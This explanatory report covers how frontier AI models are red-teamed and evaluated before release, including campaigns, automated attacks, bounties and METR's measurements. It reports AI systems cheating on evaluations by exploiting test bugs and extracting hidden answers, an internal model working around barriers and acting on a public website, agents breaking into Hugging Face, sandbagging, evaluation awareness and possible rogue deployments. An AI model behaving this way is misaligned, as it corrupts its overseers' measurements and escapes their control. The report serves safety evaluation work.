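# Involving outside testers and end users in AI model development before release

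## How a frontier model is tested before release, and who does the testing

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, such as OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, both from September 2026. Before releasing such a model, a company tests it and usually lets some outsiders test it too. The testers look for dangerous abilities, misbehaviour, ways around the safety measures, and ordinary faults that would annoy a customer. The company then uses their findings to decide whether to release the model, change it, restrict who may use it, or shelve it.

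Most of this work is called either pre-deployment evaluation or red-teaming. A pre-deployment evaluation is a planned measurement, before release, of what a model can do or tends to do. Red-teaming is less orderly, with people deliberately trying to make a model or product fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. The term comes from cybersecurity, where a red team plays the attacker, and its use varies. *What is Red Teaming?*, an industry document from the Frontier Model Forum, defines it to include any structured probing for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) uses the term more narrowly to mean stress-testing particular safeguards, and uses "probing" for experts trying a model on tasks from their own field.

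### The stages of development

Development begins with pre-training. The company runs a very large body of text and other data through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that make up the model, until it predicts well what comes next. The run is long and expensive, and usually only company staff see the results. Outsiders would find little to try anyway, since a newly pre-trained model is more likely to continue a text than to answer a question. Staff can change the data cheaply before the run, but afterwards it is hard to remove a piece of knowledge from the weights, and starting again means paying for another run.

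Post-training turns this raw model into an assistant. Staff train it on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and gets a higher score when it succeeds. They save versions of the model during training, called checkpoints. A checkpoint is often the first version that outsiders can test, and OpenAI has given early ones to independent evaluators since GPT-4. Companies also test several checkpoints themselves. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's description of a check on 1,000 test transcripts, some from two partly trained checkpoints of that model and some from the final version. Bad behaviour found at this stage is fairly easy to correct because training is still under way. Staff can add examples, change how attempts are scored or return to an earlier checkpoint. However, the finished model may behave differently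 from the checkpoint that was tested.

The company then builds safeguards against misuse. Some are refusals trained into the model, and others work outside it, as filters on inputs and outputs or checks on accounts. Anthropic's policy page (2026) still includes an October 2024 plan for four layers: controls on who gets access, classifiers that screen prompts and answers in real time, slower monitoring afterwards, and a procedure for finding and patching jailbreaks, the prompts that get past a model's restrictions. Flaws in the outer layers are usually the easiest to fix, because staff can retrain a filter without changing the model.

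A product built on the model needs its own tests. When Microsoft got early access to GPT-4 in October 2022, more than 20 of its specialists probed the model without any Microsoft safeguards. A second group of more than 50 later attacked Bing Chat, the search assistant Microsoft was building on GPT-4, in weekly rounds. The second group had a list of risks from the first group's tests, and according to the Frontier Model Forum, it still found new ones.

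The release candidate is the version a company intends to release unless testing shows a reason not to. Many outside testers become involved only at this stage. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes the work as a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again until the developer decides whether to release the model. This close to launch, a developer can tighten a filter with little disruption, but more training delays the release and makes some of the earlier test results out of date.

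Even then, the company can release the model in stages, giving it to a small group first and widening access in steps. For example, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers. The company can narrow or withdraw access while the model runs on its own servers, but not after it publishes the weights for anyone to download.

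### Four separate questions

People who test frontier models are mostly answering one of four narrow questions, because "Is it safe?" is too broad to test. Each question needs a different set-up.

A low score on a capability test may only mean that testers didn't try hard enough to get the model to show its full ability. Testers therefore work on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, fine-tuning (extra training on a narrow task) and repeated attempts to draw that ability out. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its own evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or having the model write out its reasoning first, though it thought a serious underestimate unlikely. Refusals also distort results, because a model that declines a question about viruses may still be able to answer it. Testers therefore ask for a reduced-safeguard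 model, a version without some or all of the safeguards. One common kind, the "helpful-only" model, answers any request, including harmful ones.

Testers also examine how the model tends to act when left to itself, for instance whether it lies about its work or goes beyond its instructions. The main difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in settings where the models believe they are unobserved.

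Testers check whether the safeguards hold by attacking the model with all of them switched on. For GPT-5, organisations testing cybersecurity and biology worked both with and without the safeguards, so that they could see the model's underlying ability as well as what a member of the public could get from it. But stricter safeguards can make the model less useful. A filter that blocks every mention of bacteria would do well against attackers but be useless to a microbiologist. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar problem with a monitor that can interrupt long-running AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps on their own. The first version was deliberately cautious, and staff have since been tuning it to interrupt less.

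Developers report the results in a system card, the document they publish with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. In the card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic separated the tests of safeguards, the assessment of the model's behaviour, and the evaluations that its own safety policy requires. This separation matters to readers because a good result in one of these areas is weak evidence about the others.

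### Who the testers are

Company staff do most of the testing, Kumari found in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026). They have the weights and training records and can run tests at any time. The engineers who build a model may know little about law or national security, but colleagues elsewhere in the company can fill some of that gap. Microsoft's first GPT-4 team, for example, included people from law and policy.

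Hired experts have practical knowledge from laboratories and clinics, so they can do more than check answers against a key, as an automated test does. A virologist, for example, can judge whether a model's advice would get a beginner past the point where beginners usually fail. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI asked a panel of specialists to work through biological scenarios they had devised, from start to finish, on a helpful-only model. The specialists then scored how much the model's guidance would help an expert like themselves and a novice.

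Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer and government that test models or review a company's safety evidence. Examples include METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do on their own, and SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of biology. These evaluators use methods the developer did not design, and some have seen models from several competing companies. OpenAI says it uses them partly to guard against "self-confirmation". Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss model, OpenAI tried to train dangerous abilities into it to see how far an attacker might get. Few outsiders have the computing power to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked evaluators to review its method and changed the final procedure after their comments.

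Government institutes, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and hostile states, which companies cannot ordinarily obtain. They work under agreements with the developers, and their work does not have to be tied to a particular launch. OpenAI, for example, describes AISI's attacks on its biological safeguards as a continuing collaboration.

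Users know their own jobs, and no developer can list in advance what accountants or nurses will ask of a model or paste into it. Many people using the model for weeks will reach situations that a test designer did not think of. A company's employees are often the first users.

AI companies have quickly expanded their use of outside testers. In August 2022 OpenAI began recruiting outside experts, eventually 41, to probe the unreleased GPT-4. Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts over six months of 2023, and in September of that year it adopted a written policy linking its tests to safety measures. METR later counted twelve such company policies in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By 2025 OpenAI was sending GPT-5 to outside organisations for tests of hacking, deception and long autonomous work. Evaluators then began working inside the companies. METR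 reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems, and in October it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI. In September Anthropic named Faculty, a business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, meaning a third party whose staff work inside a company with access to internal systems. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that in October evaluators and companies were still negotiating over what embedded evaluators may publish.

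### Risks that arise before release

One argument for testing inside the company is that a test just before launch comes too late for some dangers. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) makes this argument. METR wrote that pre-release testing is normal for products that mainly endanger the consumer. Car makers run crash tests, for example, and toy makers check for choking hazards. Such testing suits AI if most of the harm comes from malicious customers or mass adoption. But even if a company only stores a powerful model or uses it internally, it may already be putting outsiders at risk. Thieves can steal the weights, and employees can secretly misuse the model. AI agents can pursue goals nobody intended, sabotage research or copy their weights out of the company's computers. They may do this during training or internal use, before pre-release testing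 begins.

METR added that a company can stop misuse by customers by taking a model off its public service, and misuse by staff by ending internal use. Neither step removes the risk of theft, because the weights remain worth stealing even if nobody uses or trains the model again.

METR recommended that companies forecast a model's abilities before training it, test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest, strengthen security and internal monitoring, and tell the public how they make their decisions. It still called pre-deployment testing likely necessary, though insufficient. It also acknowledged that secrecy about a model gives some protection, so disclosure has a downside.

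In July 2026, OpenAI reported that a model in limited internal use had worked around technical barriers in ways its pre-deployment evaluations had not caught. Staff paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions. When they replayed some of the earlier situations, the monitor caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. The company then restored limited access. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a developer should begin with a small, closely watched deployment that it can halt.

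That answer weakens the case for earlier testing, since a short test would probably have missed failures that emerged only over long sessions. It also supports METR's call for monitoring. But monitored internal use can still affect the outside world, and one of the model's unauthorised actions reached a public website before OpenAI reversed it. Testing carries the same risk. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark.

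OpenAI has since moved some of its precautions to an earlier stage of development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable, and the company began to require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that when internal evaluations could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in Astra, OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. The formal risk assessments in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cover models in outside use, but cover internal models only "in some cases", for risks that come from getting around human oversight.

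METR had asked for tests before widespread internal use of a model, whereas Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a schedule for reports. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with confidential material removed. The reports cover every public model and any internal model that Anthropic judges to pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier ones. Between reports, Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks of this kind. It may well test sooner, but the deadline is for publication, and the 30 days begin when the company makes that judgement, possibly some time after staff have started using the model.

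METR has also tried an assessment that was not tied to a model's release. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR examined whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust. It expected that robustness to grow substantially within months.

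## Red-teaming by company staff, hired experts and the public

METR went into the companies to look for one particular danger, but red-teaming usually starts with a broader search for problems in a new model that nobody has thought to measure. Companies organise this work into campaigns, each covering a single model, product or area of risk. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI has run campaigns with outsiders since it tested the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022.

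### The steps of a campaign

Staff begin with threat modelling, which means working out who might cause harm with the model, to whom, and how. They look at early test results, problems with previous models and the ways they expect people to use the new one. Politics can also matter, and OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) gives that year's many elections as an example. Staff then write a few questions for each area of testing. For medicine, Ahmad and colleagues suggest asking whether the model has become overconfident and whether it invents more citations. Staff make the first choices because they see the early results first, and outside testers can later add to the list or make it more specific.

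Anthropic started from a much narrower list in its 2023 work with biosecurity experts. According to the Frontier Model Forum, staff and specialists first agreed on the most important threats and the barriers that stop people from carrying them out. They then chose tasks that tested whether a model could help someone overcome one of those barriers. A single alarming answer would have been weak evidence of this, since an attacker needs reliable help with many steps.

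Next the company picks testers to suit the questions. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour. For DALL-E 3, a later image generator, it gave more weight to experience with misinformation and biased pictures. OpenAI (2023) also advertised for a standing network of testers. It sought people of varied nationalities who had expertise in a relevant field, were fluent in more than one language and had no conflicts of interest, but it did not require experience with AI. OpenAI pays members for their time, which may be as little as five hours a year, and they work under confidentiality agreements.

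The choice of model version limits what testers can find. Early versions show the underlying risks but are awkward to use. OpenAI left the raw, pre-trained GPT-4 out of its published analysis because specialists had struggled to get anything useful from it. Testers can test a later version's trained refusals and then its filters. Only the released product, which the public is already using, also has the full system for catching and banning abusive accounts.

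Testers also need instructions and a way to reach the model. The instructions may list the model's known abilities, its safeguards and the areas that worry staff most, or they may leave testers free to explore. A programming interface suits testers who want to send many prompts by script. The ordinary app shows testers what a customer would see, and a feedback tool can display several answers side by side.

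OpenAI asks testers to record each finding in a set format, with the prompt and answer, the type of problem, how serious it seems and why. Staff then sort the findings, which can be hard because they have to decide whether an existing policy covers each example and whether the model broke it. If no policy applies, they must write one or change what they want the model to do. Testers and staff don't always agree on what is acceptable.

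Anthropic's current practice puts more weight on AI agents. In a 2026 system card, Anthropic reports single requests separately from longer conversations, and harmless requests separately from harmful ones. The card's chapter on agents covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent will read, such as a web page. Anthropic tests for this with outside red-teamers, attackers who adapt to the model's defences, and a live bug bounty, which pays people for the faults they find. For another 2026 model, Anthropic used an external red-teaming benchmark for agents that use tools. OpenAI's white paper is mostly about discovering unknown risks, whereas these tests repeatedly try a known kind of attack.

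Published results for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models are hard to compare. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 stopped 96% of prompt injections in tool use, and 99.4% with extra safeguards. VentureBeat compared these figures with a Fujitsu test in which about 20% of injection attacks worked on GPT-5, and took the gap as a sign that Anthropic had hardened its model for work as an agent. However, the attacks and the scoring differed, so the gap is weak evidence about which model was safer.

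### Three early campaigns

For an early Anthropic campaign, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 ordinary paid workers in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker held open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and tried to make it behave badly. At every turn, the worker saw two answers and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations. The researchers collected 38,961 attacks.

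Researchers also used the workers' choices to train a scoring model that predicts which of two answers people will find less harmful, and then used that model to make assistants safer. They compared four kinds of assistant, each in three sizes, without telling the workers which one they had. Assistants trained by reinforcement learning to score well on this model were harder to attack the larger they were. Another kind, which drafted sixteen answers and showed only the two least harmful, was the hardest to attack, though often because it was evasive. A third kind, which had only been given sample conversations showing good behaviour, did no better than the plain model. This surprised the researchers because the same method had worked well in their earlier tests with fixed prompts. They suggested that fixed prompts may be less hostile than a person who keeps trying.

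People often disagreed about whether an attack had worked. Three reviewers re-rated each conversation in a sample of 1,000. Agreement among the reviewers and the original worker was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, a scale on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. When the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, agreement rose to 0.49.

The attacks were also less varied than one would expect from their number. About 50 workers produced some 80% of them. Because pay depended on the number of conversations, some workers reused one template and changed a word or two each time. Nobody tried to get the models to produce malicious code, even though their training data included Python. Anthropic staff, experimenting informally, found a successful type of attack that does not appear in the published data. The main comparison between the assistants still held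 when the researchers allowed for the most prolific workers.

For GPT-4, OpenAI recruited specialists instead. The Frontier Model Forum's count of 41 is lower than the "more than 50 experts" in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), and neither document explains the difference. OpenAI started with a guess about which areas were riskiest, let the experts test them, adjusted the list, and repeated this as staff added safeguards. It acknowledged that most of the experts had advanced degrees or industry experience, and that they typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. OpenAI thought this had probably affected how they judged risks and how they probed the model's politics, and that its recruiting favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already worried about.

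OpenAI recruited testers more widely for GPT-4o, a 2024 model that can hold a spoken conversation. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages. They worked in four phases from early March to late June 2024.

| Phase | Testers | Version of the model | What testers could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early checkpoints | Send one message at a time, in speech or text |
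| 2 | 30 | Checkpoints with early safeguards | Add images and hold longer conversations |
| 3 | 65 | Checkpoints and release candidates with better safeguards | Also receive images from the model |
| 4 | 65 | Final release candidates | Talk to the model in real time, with video, in the iPhone app |

Testers in the first three phases used an internal tool, so only the last group tried the model as a customer would. Only ten people saw the model at the stage when staff could most easily change it.

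### From one conversation to a repeatable test

A red-teaming campaign gives the company a collection of examples. OpenAI told NIST, the US standards institute, that red-teaming alone cannot measure how likely or severe a harm is, because it covers many areas in little depth. Staff have to turn the examples into a test before they can measure anything.

OpenAI did this with DALL-E 3 after open-ended red-teaming found gaps, including pictures likely to spread misinformation. Suppose a tester asks for a picture of a flood that never happened in a real city and gets something that could pass for a news photograph. The tester records the request and the picture and explains the risk. Staff look for a policy on such pictures and write one if there is none. This gives them a category, which might be "realistic pictures of disasters that never happened".

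Because one request is too few to test a category, OpenAI used the testers' prompts as "seeds" and had GPT-4 write many more like them. OpenAI also says in its submission to NIST that specialists can label a "golden set" of examples for judging future models.

The next step is to grade the results automatically. A language model rewrites users' requests before they reach DALL-E 3. OpenAI used GPT-4 to check whether this model had refused a forbidden request or had rewritten it enough to make it acceptable. In the flood example, the model might remove the city's name and ask for a painting. Staff can then run the same prompts and grader on every new version with little effort and see whether the score has gone up or down.

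The test also needs requests that the system should accept, such as a geography teacher's request for a picture of a flooded street. OpenAI now grades its models for needless refusals as well as for unsafe answers. GPT-4o's tests, several of which grew out of red-teaming, measured both. When users asked the model to identify someone by voice, the share of correct refusals rose from 83% in an early version to 98% in the released one. Some such requests are permitted, such as naming the original speaker of a famous quotation, and the share of those that the model handled correctly rose from 70% to 83%.

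Some red-teaming findings lead to new research. After testers found that GPT-4 could encode and decode text, OpenAI studied whether one model could encrypt or compress a message for another model to read.

A finished test still has weaknesses. Prompts written by a model may stay close to the seeds and miss other versions of the same problem. The grader makes mistakes, and if human reviewers disagree as often as they did in Ganguli and colleagues' study, there may be no settled answer to check its grades against. The test also becomes outdated, since a model may learn to resist every attack in the set and still fail against a new one.

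OpenAI has recently dealt with part of this problem by keeping jailbreaks from human red-teaming as a standing test. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it retried jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new rounds of automated attacks. OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but it applies to the attacks in OpenAI's collection, and outsiders cannot tell how well those represent what a determined attacker would try.

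### Automated red-teaming

Human testers are slow and expensive, so companies also use AI models to attack other models. Google DeepMind tried this on Gopher, one of its early language models. One model wrote questions meant to provoke a bad answer, Gopher replied, and a third model scored the replies. According to the Frontier Model Forum, this produced about 500,000 questions, which worked as well as or better than questions people had written for earlier studies.

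Numbers like this can include a lot of repetition. An attacking model rewarded for every success soon finds one trick that works and repeats it, while one rewarded for novelty instead tends to produce attacks that are new but useless. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes an attempt to get attacks that are both varied and effective. A language model first brainstorms things an attacker might want, such as instructions for stealing a car. Staff then train a separate attacking model to get each of these from ChatGPT. It earns a reward when ChatGPT gives that specific advice, and a further reward when the attack differs from earlier ones. Setting the goal in advance makes it harder for the attacking model to earn its reward by achieving something easier.

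OpenAI reports that intensive automated red-teaming of GPT-5.6 found universal jailbreaks, which work for many different requests, and that the company extended its filters to cover more of them.

Human testers often supply the data used to build these systems. Gray Swan, an American security company, runs a platform called Arena where about 15,000 security specialists attack AI models for prizes, some of them before release. Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* reports that the company uses the results to train Shade, an agent that attacks a system continuously, and Cygnal, a filter that blocks harmful prompts and answers. One Arena contestant, a security engineer at a games company, earned $10,000 from more than 1,000 challenges in nearly a year. Forbes BiH counted 11 system cards for leading models that mention Gray Swan. The company's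 co-founder Zico Kolter also sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation.

Automated red-teaming works best when people can describe a failure in advance, because they have to give the attacking model a goal and the scoring model a rule, at least in outline. GPT-4o's testers, for example, knew at once that something was wrong when they heard it imitate a user's voice. An attacking model set up to elicit illegal advice would not have been designed to flag that. Automated systems are also bad at judging whether a joke is insulting in a particular country or whether a laboratory protocol would work. Ahmad and colleagues suggest automating the repetitive work and using people where they add most. They also expect judging to get harder for people, because more capable models give answers that only a specialist can assess.

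### Contests and bounties

A company can also open red-teaming to almost anyone. Ahmad and colleagues list public contests as one source of outside testers, and cite the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, held at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023.

In August 2025 OpenAI held a contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, with $500,000 in prizes for finding new faults in its two gpt-oss models. It was looking for cases where the models cheated at their tasks, deceived people, hid their abilities during tests or misused tools. OpenAI argued that such faults can be subtle and that thousands of independent people would be more likely to find them than a small team.

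The contest's timing limited what it could do for gpt-oss itself, because OpenAI had already published the weights. As Weedon (2025) pointed out in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, the company could no longer enforce safeguards or withdraw access. A winning entry could still help OpenAI with its next model or serve as a warning to businesses building on gpt-oss.

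Unlike a contest, a bounty stays open and pays for each valid report. OpenAI has long paid for reports of security holes in its computer systems, and in March 2026 it added a public bounty for ways of abusing its AI products. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) lists what qualifies, including text that hijacks an agent and makes it leak a user's data, and ways around an account ban. An agent hijack must work at least half the time, and ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* adds that every report must point to a definite fix.

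These rules save OpenAI from paying for flukes and vague complaints, but they also exclude some real dangers. A hijack that works once in fifty attempts would not qualify, although it would still be useful to an attacker who can reach thousands of users. The public programme also excludes general jailbreaks. OpenAI handles some of these in private campaigns, including one on biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that researchers must apply to join. It has good reason to keep this testing private, since a public search for ways to get biological weapons advice could spread those methods.

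### Objections and replies

Weedon welcomed the gpt-oss contest but objected that OpenAI alone decided which risks counted and what evidence to accept. OpenAI asked for undiscovered faults without explaining which faults it already knew about or whether it had fixed them. She thought the emphasis on "determined attackers" drew attention away from harm already happening to vulnerable people, and from known weaknesses such as poor performance in some languages. She wrote that outsiders cannot tell real safety work from "accountability theater" unless OpenAI publishes which risks it chose to fix and why, and whether the findings changed anything.

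Much of this applies to hired testers as well. OpenAI would reply that its staff know the model best, that outside testers can widen the scope, and that its system cards report the main findings. It has also recruited more broadly since GPT-4. These are good reasons to let staff draft the first list of risks, but they don't justify letting the company also make the final decisions. Ahmad and colleagues themselves write that red-teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and a way to hold companies accountable for the risks it uncovers.

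Early access to a model also raises a problem of fairness among testers, and the white paper offers no remedy. Many red-teamers do research or run businesses of their own, and seeing the model early gives them a head start over competitors.

The objection that nobody knows how much a campaign has missed is harder to answer. There is no complete list of a model's faults to compare the findings with, and Ganguli and colleagues call the range of possible harms "unknown and unbounded". A company can make a rough estimate by having a second group test the model, as Microsoft did with Bing Chat, and seeing how many of that group's findings are new. But a second group finding nothing new is weak evidence of full coverage, because two groups with similar backgrounds may overlook the same things.

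Red-teamers have to think like abusers and read what the model produces. Ahmad and colleagues warn that this can cause psychological harm, especially to people from marginalised groups, and recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent.

Ganguli and colleagues took several precautions of this kind. They warned workers about the material and let them choose topics they could tolerate. Reviewers, who read other people's attacks, could preview conversations and skip them, and they shared a chat channel with each other and the researchers. In an optional survey, reviewers mostly reported positive feelings about the task, and some called it fun. However, people who found the work upsetting may have left early or ignored the survey. The survey also provides little evidence about how the work affects specialists in child abuse or terrorism, who can't choose a milder topic. Automated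 attacks reduce how much people have to read, but someone still has to check whether the grader judged the worst examples correctly.

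## Capability and behaviour tests by independent evaluators

Third-party evaluators usually gather evidence for and against a specific claim about a model, such as that it could not run an AI research project by itself, whereas red-teamers look for any failures they can find. METR tests such claims about autonomous work, and SecureBio does so for biology. Irregular, a security company, tests how well models can hack. Apollo Research studies scheming, which means a model secretly pursuing goals that nobody gave it.

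When they go wrong, ability tests tend to make a model look weaker than it is, while behaviour tests tend to make it look better behaved than it would be elsewhere.

### From a claim to a report

In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release to assess whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research and development at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR said it was not checking whether Opus 5.5 had crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policies or had particular alignment properties, which concern whether a model's aims match what people intended.

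The evaluator then needs tasks that can stand in for the work the claim describes. METR could not have a model do a year of Anthropic's research, so it used five smaller tasks. One was a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another used a collection of rated conceptual arguments to test reasoning more than engineering. A useful task resembles the real work and has a result the evaluator can check, but this combination is hard to achieve because problems with clear answers are usually tidier than research.

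The next step is elicitation. A model can't edit files or run programs unaided, so the evaluator puts it in a harness, software that carries out the model's commands on a computer and returns the results. A poor harness can make a model seem less capable than it is. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding harness. It also gave METR a "railfree" version of the model and access to the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

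Evaluators run a task several times, because a model may solve it once and fail the next time. Software can score the results when there is something definite to check, such as whether a program passes hidden tests. A score is hard to interpret without a comparison, so METR converts its scores into hours of skilled human work, while Apollo mostly compares a new model with older ones.

A third option is to estimate how much a model adds to what people can do. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from November 2026, teams of specialists worked through biological scenarios with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that this result did not cross its next biological threshold, but complained that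 nobody had explained how high the number would have to be to cross it. An evaluator can avoid that argument by agreeing with the developer beforehand on which result would count against the claim that a model is below the threshold.

Staff also read transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did. They may find that a failure came from a broken tool or that a success came from cheating. METR has published a dataset of behaviours that distort evaluation results, including sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. The evaluator then drafts a report, which the developer usually reviews before anyone else sees it.

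### GPT-5.6 Sol and the three time horizons

METR's best-known measure of ability is the time horizon, which is based on a suite of software tasks. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to complete it. METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January to 228 tasks, including 31 that are eight hours or longer. The model attempts the tasks, and METR fits a curve that shows how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. A model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in a few minutes, and it will still fail some tasks that take a person half an hour.

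Time-horizon estimates worked tolerably well for earlier models. In November 2025 METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350. The range was wide, but narrow enough for METR to call the model a low-risk, incremental improvement.

When METR (2026) tried the same measurement on GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested on the same harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using a strategy the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

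METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

The estimates differ so much because the cheating affected some of the long tasks that matter most for a strong model. If a model cheated on all six attempts at a 20-hour task, for example, METR's usual method would count no successes. Accepting the cheating would give the model a perfect score, and discarding those runs would leave METR with no data on that task. When this happens on several of the longest tasks, little data remains to show where the curve should fall.

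Counting cheats as failures makes sense if the worry is automated research, since a model that fakes its results is a poor researcher. But this can underestimate the model, which might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting cheats as successes credits the model with work it never did, although finding a hole in a test environment is itself a skill, and it matters a great deal if the worry is hacking. Discarding the runs can bias the results even though it seems neutral, because it removes the tasks on which the model cheated, and those are unlikely to be a random selection.

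METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The 11.3-hour figure assumes METR caught all the cheating, and any it missed would push the figure up. METR also thinks the prompts in its harness and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have produced a different number. The 270-hour figure is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The upper end of the interval for the 71-hour figure is more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 when they put on boots.

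METR nevertheless judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, would not make fully automated AI research possible, and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own test did little to support it. A trend is also a poor way to spot a model that departs from it, which is a large part of the reason for testing each model separately.

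*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### Claude Opus 5.5 and a longer look

METR tested Opus 5.5 over 10 business days through an API, a connection that lets outside software send the model requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the company's internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and that external testing had "produced findings consistent with this determination". Findings can be consistent with a conclusion while providing little support for it, and tests of a model's ability are indirect evidence of how fast a company is working.

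METR later investigated much more closely, with extensive access to private information, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the investigation took 11 weeks. METR estimated that since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

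This does not directly contradict Anthropic's statement in September. The 1.9 figure covers acceleration from all causes, and METR attributed most, but not all, of it to AI. METR also considered a later date and stronger models that Anthropic had not released. But the interval includes 2, so it would be wrong to read the September statement as meaning that the company was far from a doubling.

Some of the evidence is weak because it relies on people judging how much AI helps them, which they are not good at. Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers, the median answer was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and METR gave reasons to doubt even that.

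On the same day, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. That view depends on what was happening inside the company, so an evaluator with only a model and a set of tasks would have had trouble reaching it.

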